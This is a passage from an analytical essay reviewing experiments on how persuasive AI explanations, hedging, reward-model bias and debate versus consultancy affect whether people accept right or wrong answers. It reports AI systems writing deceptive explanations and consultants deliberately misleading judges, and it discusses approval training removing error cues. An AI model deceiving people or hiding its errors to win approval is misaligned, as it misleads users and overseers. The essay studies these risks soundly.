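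These contradictions are a nearly ideal example of a cue that appears only with wrong answers. Deleting them would not have helped with right answers, and would have raised acceptance of the affected wrong ones by 13.6 points. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a quarter of its wrong explanations contradict themselves, deleting the contradictions would lead people to accept about three more wrong answers per thousand, a real but modest loss. There were only three contradictions, each tied to its own question, so the 13.6 points may partly reflect how easy those particular answers were to doubt.

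*CANDY* (2025), a larger test of how well language models check Chinese misinformation, also suggests that flaws and errors tend to occur together. It reports flawed explanations for 91.2 per cent of wrong verdicts and 8.8 per cent of right ones. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so they may instead show how the flawed explanations divide between wrong and right verdicts, but the pattern holds on either reading.

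### Whether raters penalise hedges

Zhou and colleagues found a small bias against hedging in raters' choices across four public datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons raters picked hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Raters didn't favour emphatic wording. Some of the hedged texts may have been rejected correctly, since models hedge more when they are wrong.

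The reward model had a far stronger bias. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters prefer the plain version more than 99 per cent of the time. The scores may exaggerate the bias, because the test used bare openings such as "I think it's", which would rarely appear in a reward model's training data. Still, a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one.

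Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones that rank near the top of a current benchmark. All five preferred a flatly stated wrong answer to the same answer prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing between the right and wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

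The bias can also be partly fixed. Fein and colleagues compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it before scoring. Afterwards the models tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and direct answers on those they had got right, and their average score on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. The study didn't test whether chatbots trained with these reward models pick up the bias.

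Evidence from chatbots themselves is less clear-cut. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that only 5 per cent of answers expressed any degree of certainty unless the prompt asked for it. In the GPT and Llama 2 families, earlier versions hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, while versions trained with RLHF used emphatic wording more often than they hedged. The newer models that Park and colleagues studied still leaned towards certainty but hedged fairly often. Words such as "definitely" appeared in 35 to 50 per cent of their responses, and words such as "might" in 24 to 48 per cent. Two of the three prompts in that study asked for a level of certainty, so those models may hedge less in ordinary use.

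Confident wording also makes other cues harder to notice. Park and colleagues rewrote the same reasoning in three tones, and workers reported an error 50.4 per cent of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident. Tone made no clear difference to how much the workers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

### Longer explanations

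Longer explanations can make readers more confident without giving them better grounds for confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o was right after reading the model's explanation. People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after an answer accompanied only by a statement of certainty.

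To test whether that confidence was well placed, Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Readers of the long explanations scored 0.54 and readers of the bare answers 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained fairly good information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

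The effect doesn't simply grow with length, however. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 items from a critical-thinking test. For seven items, the researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning alone, so the two no longer matched. Participants spotted about 54 per cent of the wrong answers when the text was of medium length, 25 per cent when it was short and 31 per cent when it was long. With only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, the peak at medium length could easily come from the particular items.

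Training may no longer favour length, either. The oldest reward model that Fein and colleagues tested scored long answers higher, but several newer ones penalised them because developers had selected training data to remove that preference. Some now score a concise wrong answer above a long right one. This may not help readers, since a short explanation gives them fewer chances to spot a contradiction.

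### Losses beyond the single answer

The formula covers one decision at a time, but people also use errors to learn when to distrust a model. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 50-question game in which players could either rely on an AI assistant's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. They saw the result after each question. In one version the assistant always sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. Players learned the pattern within about 20 questions, and on average they made the right choice 97 per cent of the time.

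In another version, the assistant worded five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 questions. Its wording was reliable for the remaining 30, but players made the right choice in only 86 per cent of them. When the assistant had instead hedged on five right answers, players later recovered fully, to 98 per cent. Each version had only 25 players, who played for points, but the difference matters because Vodrahalli and colleagues' gains came from making advice sound surer than it was. This experiment suggests that confident errors may keep harming people's decisions even after the wording becomes reliable.

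Those players also had feedback. A user without it, like the woman with the sachet, may have only a contradiction in the explanation to tell her that the model is weak on medicines. Without that contradiction, she will conclude that the model is reliable. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who watch a model write poems tend to assume it won't stumble on simple arithmetic. Models have failure patterns that developers could teach to users. In the study, teaching these patterns helped people anticipate when a model was likely to be wrong, but the study did not show that it made people and model more accurate when working together.

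Without such lessons, people's confidence can rise more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 6 points and their confidence by 11. When people also saw the model's stated confidence, their accuracy rose by 7.5 points and their confidence by 16.

People who are satisfied also ask fewer follow-up questions, which are one of the most common ways for a conversation to expose an error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65.3 per cent of participants who saw a wrong answer without an explanation wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6 per cent of those who saw a wrong answer with an explanation.

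Developers lose information too, since they learn about errors partly from complaints. Even a weak cue helps them, because only one reader has to notice it. If 30 per cent of readers would spot a particular error, the chance that at least one of ten spots it is 97 per cent, assuming they judge independently. If a more polished explanation cuts that share to 3 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Readers who notice an error may also not report it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people paid to correct an AI's suggestions had a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work. Where a company trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, missed errors can also make the model worse, because a thumbs-up for a wrong answer counts as a success in the next round of training.

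### Weak cues and false alarms

Defenders of persuasion can reply that error cues never helped readers much. Nearly 70 per cent of Kim and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and Friedman and colleagues' participants missed roughly half or more of the wrong conclusions, even though the reasoning above each one contradicted it. If most readers overlook a cue, removing it can't harm them much.

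Noticing a cue may not help, either. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that hedged only when its internal confidence was low, by selecting cases in which its wording happened to match its confidence. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they answered no more of the questions correctly. When they overrode the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They had no better answers to fall back on, so f₀ in the formula was low.

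Cues also appear alongside right answers, where they are false alarms. In Park and colleagues' study, 15.5 per cent of the workers who read flawless reasoning reported an error in it. If ten of a model's 100 explanations contained a contradiction and the rest were flawless, readers who reported errors at the same rates as the workers would correctly report one in about seven explanations and wrongly report one in about 14. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that some ways of displaying a model's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their final answers, and found no sign that the drop depended on whether the model was right.

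Some hedging is also evasive, and a warning on every sentence doesn't show readers where the errors are likely to be. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training image-captioning models with a penalty for hedging, because a model could otherwise game the judge by never committing itself. Beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length, each extra hedge multiplies the score by about 0.905.

The reply is right about some cues and wrong about others, and the formula can separate them. Suppose that a cue lowers acceptance equally for right and wrong answers, and that π is the share of answers carrying the cue that are right. Deleting the cue then helps users if

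$$\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} > \frac{f_0}{1 - f_1}$$

The strength of the cue cancels out, so although most people miss a cue, this affects only how much deleting it matters, not whether deleting it helps or harms users. The model's overall accuracy matters only insofar as it affects the accuracy of the answers that carry the cue. If users' fallback accuracy is 60 per cent when the model is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong, the right-hand side is 1, so they gain from deleting a cue if more than half of the answers carrying it are right. In the example above, about two thirds of the alarms were false, so users with these fallback accuracies would be better off without the alarms.

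Contradictions like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment fail the test completely, since none of the answers containing them was right. The hedges of 2023 also fail it. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their certainty, only 32 per cent of the hedged answers were correct. A newer model's hedged answers may well be right more than half the time, and then the result depends on the reader. If readers would check a hedged answer, and end up right 98 per cent of the time when the model was right and 90 per cent when it was wrong, the hedge is worth keeping unless about 98 per cent of the hedged answers are right.

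## Whether convincing explanations raise acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a model's answers, right or wrong, or it can change how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The argument for rewarding persuasion depends only on the first effect, as long as the model is usually right. The argument against it is that people will also get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the cues that reveal errors will be gone. Experiments that vary the explanation while keeping the answer the same can show which effects occur, but only if they measure the two separately.

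### Readiness and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, does this better than discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates. The theory assumes that the reader forms an impression of how plausible each answer is after reading it with its explanation. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but many wrong ones seem more plausible than many right ones. The reader accepts an answer if the impression passes a threshold.

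Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that right answers leave and the average impression that wrong ones leave, in standard deviations. A reader who can't tell them apart has a sensitivity of zero. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. It is negative for a reader who accepts answers readily and positive for a reluctant one. If readers accept a share A₁ of right answers and A₀ of wrong ones, then

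$$d' = z(A_1) - z(A_0) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(A_1) + z(A_0)\,]$$

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1.

In the invented example of 100 questions, more convincing explanations cut discernment by a third, but sensitivity barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.76. The criterion fell from −0.14 to −0.90. Readers had become much readier to accept answers but could tell right ones from wrong ones about as well as before. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers narrowed because acceptance of right answers was nearing its maximum and could not rise as much. A fall in discernment is therefore weak evidence that explanations have lost their error cues.

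In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites, along with a language model's true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group got no explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

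| What participants saw | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two using the formulas above. The differences between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.16), so the safest reading is that the explanations changed little. If they are real, explaining the verdict seems to have changed only readiness, since sensitivity is the same to two decimal places.

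The documents are probably the reason. About 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to follow links to outside pages and mostly didn't. Explanations did replace some of this checking. Of the people without one, 83 per cent opened all the documents, against 55 and 57 per cent in the two explanation groups. This did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations referred to particular passages and almost everyone still opened at least one document.

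### Turning the persuasion up

Most experiments compare an explanation with none. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also varied how persuasive the explanation was, which comes closer to the question about training. Its 320 online participants each read descriptions of 20 people. Half of the participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether an adult earned more than about $108,000 a year. GPT-4o gave them a prediction for each person. A quarter of the participants got no explanation with it. The rest also read an explanation, which GPT-4o had been prompted to write either plainly, in "a persuasive style", or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

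The propaganda prompt worked as intended. In one explanation, GPT-4o described an executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make decisions less accurate and lead people to follow the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with a plain explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and probably with a persuasive one too, although that difference was not significant. In the propaganda condition the increase tapered off, and people took much longer to decide. They may have found the text unconvincing. Adding an explanation had more effect on how often people followed the AI than making the explanation more persuasive.

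An unplanned exploratory analysis split these results by whether GPT-4o was right. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. The researchers read this as reduced discernment, but the finding comes from plain reliance rates, so it could reflect a lower threshold for accepting any answer as well as a lower sensitivity to whether the answer is right. Fewer people beat the AI's own accuracy in the two persuasive conditions (22.5 and 23.8 per cent) than with the prediction alone or a plain explanation (30.0 and 31.2 per cent), but that difference was not significant either.

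The unchanged accuracy is also weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks. GPT-4o was right only about 67 to 69 per cent of the time on the students and 72 to 76 per cent on incomes. Because there were only two possible answers, accepting a right prediction instead of rejecting it raises accuracy, and accepting a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. Suppose explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike by five percentage points. With a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would gain 3.5 points from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones, and the net gain of two points would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the net gain would be four points.

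### An adviser that is right three times in four

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did detect a gain in an experiment with used cars, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 online adverts were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the adverts so that exactly 75 per cent of its advice was right. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw an explanation.

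Explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.9 percentage points, which only just passed the researchers' preset test for significance. People followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time with an explanation and 69.9 per cent without, and wrong advice 62.3 per cent of the time with an explanation and 60.0 per cent without. The increase for wrong advice could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two increases.

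These figures go straight into the break-even formula. The task has two options, so the fallback accuracy is 0 when the advice is right and 1 when it is wrong, and the formula shrinks to

$$\Delta = p \cdot a - (1 - p) \cdot b = 0.75 \times 4.7 - 0.25 \times 2.3 \approx 2.95 \text{ points}$$

This nearly matches the measured gain, as expected. The break-even accuracy is 2.3/(2.3 + 4.7), or about 33 per cent. That figure is favourable to explanations because it assumes the difference between 4.7 and 2.3 is real. If explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, the break-even accuracy is 50 per cent. In signal-detection terms, the criterion moved from −0.39 to −0.49 and sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.35. Participants judged the advice poorly with or without an explanation.

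One feature of the experiment was also close to purely persuasive. Half the participants saw the overall advice along with two other assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and one based only on its specifications. The researchers set the overall advice to be right 75 per cent of the time whether or not these assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. People still treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. When they disagreed, showing them made no difference.

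Even so, people who saw the separate assessments made 2.2 points more right decisions overall, though this could be chance. The four groups got between 62 and 67 per cent of the cars right. Anyone who always followed the advice would have got 75 per cent, so almost any push towards following it would have helped.

### How the mix of answers changes the verdict

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies reporting that explanations improved decisions people made with an AI's help. In every study, the AI would have done better alone. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people helped by the AI 75 per cent. Explanations that only made people follow the AI more often would therefore also have improved their decisions.

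"Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent with the confidence figure alone and 88 per cent with an explanation as well. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

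The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy by 5 points on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Participants learned the right answer after every review, so they may have come to distrust the AI even when its highlights were convincing.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing explanations for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Of the 25 low-confidence recommendations in each set of reviews, 18 were right, so much of the extra doubt was about correct recommendations.

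*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly what arguing both sides does. In its experiment, 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Those without help got 59 per cent right. Those who read an explanation from GPT-3.5, whose verdicts were 78 per cent accurate, got 74 per cent right. Those who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs got 73 per cent right but took two and a half times as long. Another group read GPT-3.5's best case for each side, with no overall verdict.

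When GPT-3.5's verdict was right, readers of the one-sided explanation agreed with it 87 per cent of the time, and readers of both sides reached the same verdict 73 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figures were 65 and 44 per cent. Hearing both sides made people more cautious about agreeing (the criterion was −0.23, against −0.76 for one side) but hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones (sensitivity was 0.76, against 0.74). Sensitivity was higher among people who could read the Wikipedia paragraphs, at 0.91 with the paragraphs alone and 0.95 in a fifth group that also saw the one-sided explanation. With only 16 people in each group these are rough estimates, but they fit the idea that a persuasive format mostly shifts people's threshold for agreeing, while evidence they can inspect improves their judgement.

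When people reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7 per cent of cases). As a rough estimate, if polishing had removed these contradictions and those readers had accepted the verdict, acceptance of wrong verdicts would have risen from 65 to about 79 per cent, and sensitivity would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.3. Accuracy over all the claims would have dropped by about 3 points. The true loss would probably be smaller, because some of those readers would have doubted the verdict for other reasons.

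Whether extra readiness helps depends on where the threshold already is. The criterion that gives users the most right decisions is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{(1-p)\,f_0}{p\,(1-f_1)}\right)$$

The fraction is what users could lose by accepting wrong answers divided by what they could gain by accepting right ones. If half the answers are right and there are two options, the fraction is 1 and the best criterion is zero. Warren and colleagues' participants already had a criterion slightly below zero, so making them readier to accept answers would have done a little harm, assuming that using a right prediction and setting aside a wrong one are equally good. If three quarters of the answers are right, the fraction is a third. For people with a sensitivity of about 0.3, like the car buyers, the best criterion is then about −3.7, which means accepting practically everything. The car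 buyers' criterion was −0.39.

The next table applies the same calculation to measured changes in acceptance. Each row shows how many percentage points an explanation or other feature added to acceptance, and how that would change the share of right decisions if the model were right 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

| Comparison | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Model right 50% | Model right 75% | Model right 90% |
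|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues: verdict explained or not | +3.3 | +4.0 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Mishra and colleagues: advice explained or not | +4.7 | +2.3 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Mishra and colleagues: separate assessments shown or not | +4.9 | +6.1 | −0.6 | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| Si and colleagues: one side argued instead of both | +14 | +21 | −3.5 | +5.3 | +10.5 |
| Si and colleagues: one-sided explanation instead of Wikipedia | +8 | +19 | −5.5 | +1.3 | +5.3 |

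In four of the five rows, acceptance of wrong answers rose more than acceptance of right ones. Those four show a loss in overall accuracy when the model is right half the time, but all five show a gain when it is right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers often make half the answers wrong to see enough errors to measure how people handle them. That is a sensible way to estimate acceptance of wrong answers, but the overall accuracy in such an experiment mostly reflects the mix of right and wrong answers the researchers chose.

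The right-hand column is probably too optimistic. It assumes that people would respond to a highly accurate model as they did to these models, but people who know that a model is nearly always right may already accept most of its answers, which leaves explanations less room to raise acceptance. The table also covers only decisions between two options, so it leaves out users who would otherwise have looked up the answer.

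### Prompted explanations and trained ones

When a model is trying to mislead, explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, which would make b larger than a in the formula. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or deceptive labels without explanations did.

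A mistaken model doesn't usually write like one that is trying to deceive. GPT-3.5's wrong explanations often contained signs that they were wrong, as did some of those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Training on approval could remove these signs and make honest mistakes more like deliberate deception, but none of these experiments tested that. The researchers obtained their explanations by prompting a model, highlighting words or, for the LSAT questions, writing the arguments themselves.

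The difference matters most for the propaganda condition, in which reliance stopped rising when GPT-4o wrote like a propagandist. Readers can recognise a prompted style and discount it, but an approval reward reinforces whatever worked on the raters, which may be a missing caveat or a smoother transition that no reader would think of as persuasion. The propaganda result is therefore weak evidence of how far reliance would rise with explanations whose persuasiveness people didn't notice.

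GPT-4o's plain explanations may already have had much of the polish that approval training gives, because OpenAI trains its models partly on people's approval. If so, some of the effect of that training is included in the clear rise in reliance from no explanation to a plain one. Isolating the effect would require comparing the same model before and after approval training, and counting how often people accept right and wrong answers from each version.

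Such a comparison would also have to account for changes in the answers themselves. Training on approval can make a model more accurate as well as more convincing, at least at first. By contrast, GPT-4o's predictions were nearly the same under all three prompts, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three predictions matched.

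## Whether training for approval favours true or false claims

In the experiments so far, researchers held each answer fixed and varied the explanation. But a model trained for approval can learn either to write a more convincing case for the same answer or to switch to whichever answer is easiest to defend. If right answers are usually easier to defend, training for approval will push the model towards them.

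Training for approval might plausibly favour true claims because true statements are consistent with each other. Someone defending a right answer can therefore use any relevant fact, but someone defending a wrong answer has to be careful about which facts to mention. In the sachet example, an advocate of Output B can invite the woman to read out the ingredients, while an advocate of Output A has to keep her attention on symptoms.

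Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based a training method called debate on this idea in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that this rewards honesty as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That requires someone to be there to refute the lie, but a chatbot user usually hears from only one side.

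An advantage for right answers at the start of training is also not enough, because it has to last as training makes the model more persuasive.

### One advocate or two

In the best-known test of this, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges hard comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. In a debate, two models that had read the story argued for opposing answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, and the judge or a stand-in could question it between rounds. The researchers ran each consultancy for both answers, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

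To vary persuasiveness, the researchers had a model write up to 32 drafts of each argument. A second model, which hadn't seen the story either and wasn't told which answer was right, then picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. This method changes no parameters, but it applies the same kind of pressure as an approval reward because it selects for drafts a judge would approve of.

Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of this optimisation, and rated them on the Elo scale that chess players use. They gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The chance that the right side wins is

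$$P(\text{right side wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{wrong}} - E_{\text{right}})/400}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

Models had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters, as the optimistic conjecture predicts. This result held for three judge models, and human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters than with the best one.

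For consultants, by contrast, optimisation helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so a consultant arguing for a wrong answer gains more from searching through drafts, some of which may be deceptive.

The table shows the judges' accuracy with the most heavily optimised debaters and consultants in the main comparison, where GPT-4-Turbo chose from 16 drafts.

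| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges and 953 judgements, and debate's lead over consultancy was significant. People judging with no help answered a separate set of questions, so that column is only roughly comparable. Even so, people did much better with a consultant than with no help, although the consultant deliberately misled them half the time.

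These figures also show how strongly approval favoured the truth. Suppose a model earns one point when the judge picks its answer and nothing otherwise. Switching from the wrong answer to the right one raises its expected reward by twice the judge's accuracy minus one. With human judges, the increase is 0.76 of a point in debate and 0.56 in consultancy. With a language model as judge, it is 0.52 in debate and only 0.08 in consultancy. Approval favoured the truth in all four cases, but when a model judged a lone consultant, the reward for being right was so small that a slight improvement in persuasive skill could have outweighed it.

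The judges' mistakes help to explain the difference. In 74 per cent of the consultancies they misjudged, they had failed to draw out key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. The most common problem in misjudged debates, found in 67 per cent of them, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Greater skill would help consultants hide evidence and help debaters find better quotations.

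### What the quotations did

Debaters and consultants could quote from the story, and a program checked whether the quoted words appeared in it. The judge saw which quotations had passed and was told to trust only those. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the judge model became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because advocates of wrong answers could lie more easily. When they left only the quotations, accuracy was higher than in the main experiment. So the arguments, the part most like an explanation, helped the side that was wrong.

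Without checked quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Verified quotations can still mislead by omission, as the consultancies show. The judge model also believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the researchers rewrote its instructions.

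Some of the truth's advantage may also have come from the models' training. Models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even after the researchers told them not to. The researchers adjusted the prompts and chose questions with tempting wrong answers to reduce this, but were still unsure whether debate would work with deceptive models. If a model argues badly for falsehoods because it has learned to be honest, that doesn't show that falsehoods are hard to argue for. Training for approval might also weaken that honesty.

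Debate did less well where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 judging debates between copies of itself was less accurate than GPT-4 answering without debate, except on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Claude 2 did not improve either when it judged debates by GPT-4. The main result is for judges who lack a text the debaters have, so it may not apply to judges who have the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

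Judges can also prefer features unrelated to truth. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers set strict word limits. An ordinary approval reward has no such limit unless developers add one.

### A consultant who is usually right

A user reading a chatbot's answer is much like the judge of a consultancy. She reads a case made by a system that may know more than she does. She can ask it questions, but nobody points out what it has omitted. For this reason, Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF.

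Consultancy is a worst case in two ways. A consultant with a wrong answer tries to mislead, while a chatbot that gives one is usually just mistaken. The consultant is also wrong half the time, and Michael and colleagues note that a model trained with RLHF may be right more often.

As in the previous section, the even split has a large effect on the results. With A₁ and A₀ again standing for the acceptance rates, the judges' accuracy in these consultancies is

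$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,A_1 + (1 - A_0)\,]$$

If a consultant were so persuasive that judges always agreed with it, A₁ and A₀ would both be 1, and accuracy would be 50 per cent. (Khan and colleagues added this point to their data when fitting the downward line.) More persuasion must therefore eventually lower accuracy, even if judges remain just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a neutral criterion of zero, so that she accepts 77 per cent of right answers and 23 per cent of wrong ones. If persuasion lowers her criterion to −1 without changing her sensitivity, she accepts 96 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Her acceptance of wrong answers rises by almost twice as many percentage points as her acceptance of right ones. Her accuracy falls from 77 to 68 per cent if the consultant is right half the time, but rises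 from 77 to 90 per cent if the consultant is right 90 per cent of the time.

The downward trend for consultants could therefore mean that judges became worse at spotting wrong answers, or only that they became more willing to agree. To tell which, we need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which Michael and colleagues report. They used the same kind of questions as Khan and colleagues, but most of their consultants were people, including 12 students from New York University's debating team. GPT-4 was the consultant in the other sessions, and people judged all of them.

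Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Judges were right in 74 per cent of all sessions with a human consultant, so they accepted about 88 per cent of right answers if the assignments were evenly split. GPT-4 was much less convincing, and judges accepted 74 per cent of its right answers and only 13 per cent of its wrong ones. Michael and colleagues think that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie concluded that it was defending the wrong answer, but that judges never fully lost their doubts when it was honest. The clumsy lies were error cues, and skilled human consultants left fewer of them.

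The last column of the table reweights the acceptance rates to a consultant who is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion | Judges' accuracy, consultant right 50% | Judges' accuracy, consultant right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 | 80% | 75% |
| People | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 | 74% | 85% |

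Judges did worse with the more persuasive consultant than with the less persuasive one when it was right half the time, but would do about 10 points better with it if it were right 90 per cent of the time. They would do equally well with either consultant if both were right about 66 per cent of the time.

The acceptance rates in this calculation are uncertain because they come from only 96 sessions with human consultants and 76 with GPT-4. Human consultants also quoted more than twice as much of the story per round as GPT-4 did, so some of their success with right answers came from giving judges better evidence.

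As with the earlier reweighting, the judges' expectations matter more, because they knew this consultant was as likely to be wrong as right. Accepting every answer from a consultant that was right nine times in ten would give 90 per cent accuracy, better than either figure in the last column. Judges who set the best threshold, using the formula for c* from the previous section, would reach about 92 per cent with GPT-4 and 91 per cent with the human consultants. They would do slightly better with the less persuasive consultant because its wrong answers are easier to spot.

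On this evidence, persuasion helps mainly by making people less wary of an adviser that is in fact accurate. Telling people how accurate the adviser is would have the same benefit without hiding its errors, if they acted on the information. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study only partly did.

### Training a model to persuade

Picking the best of several drafts only approximates training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, changed the model itself. They first trained a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of earlier debates. They then had it debate copies of itself and rewarded it for speeches that made a judge more confident in its side, regardless of which answer was right. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that couldn't read the stories, much like a rater without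 access to the source.

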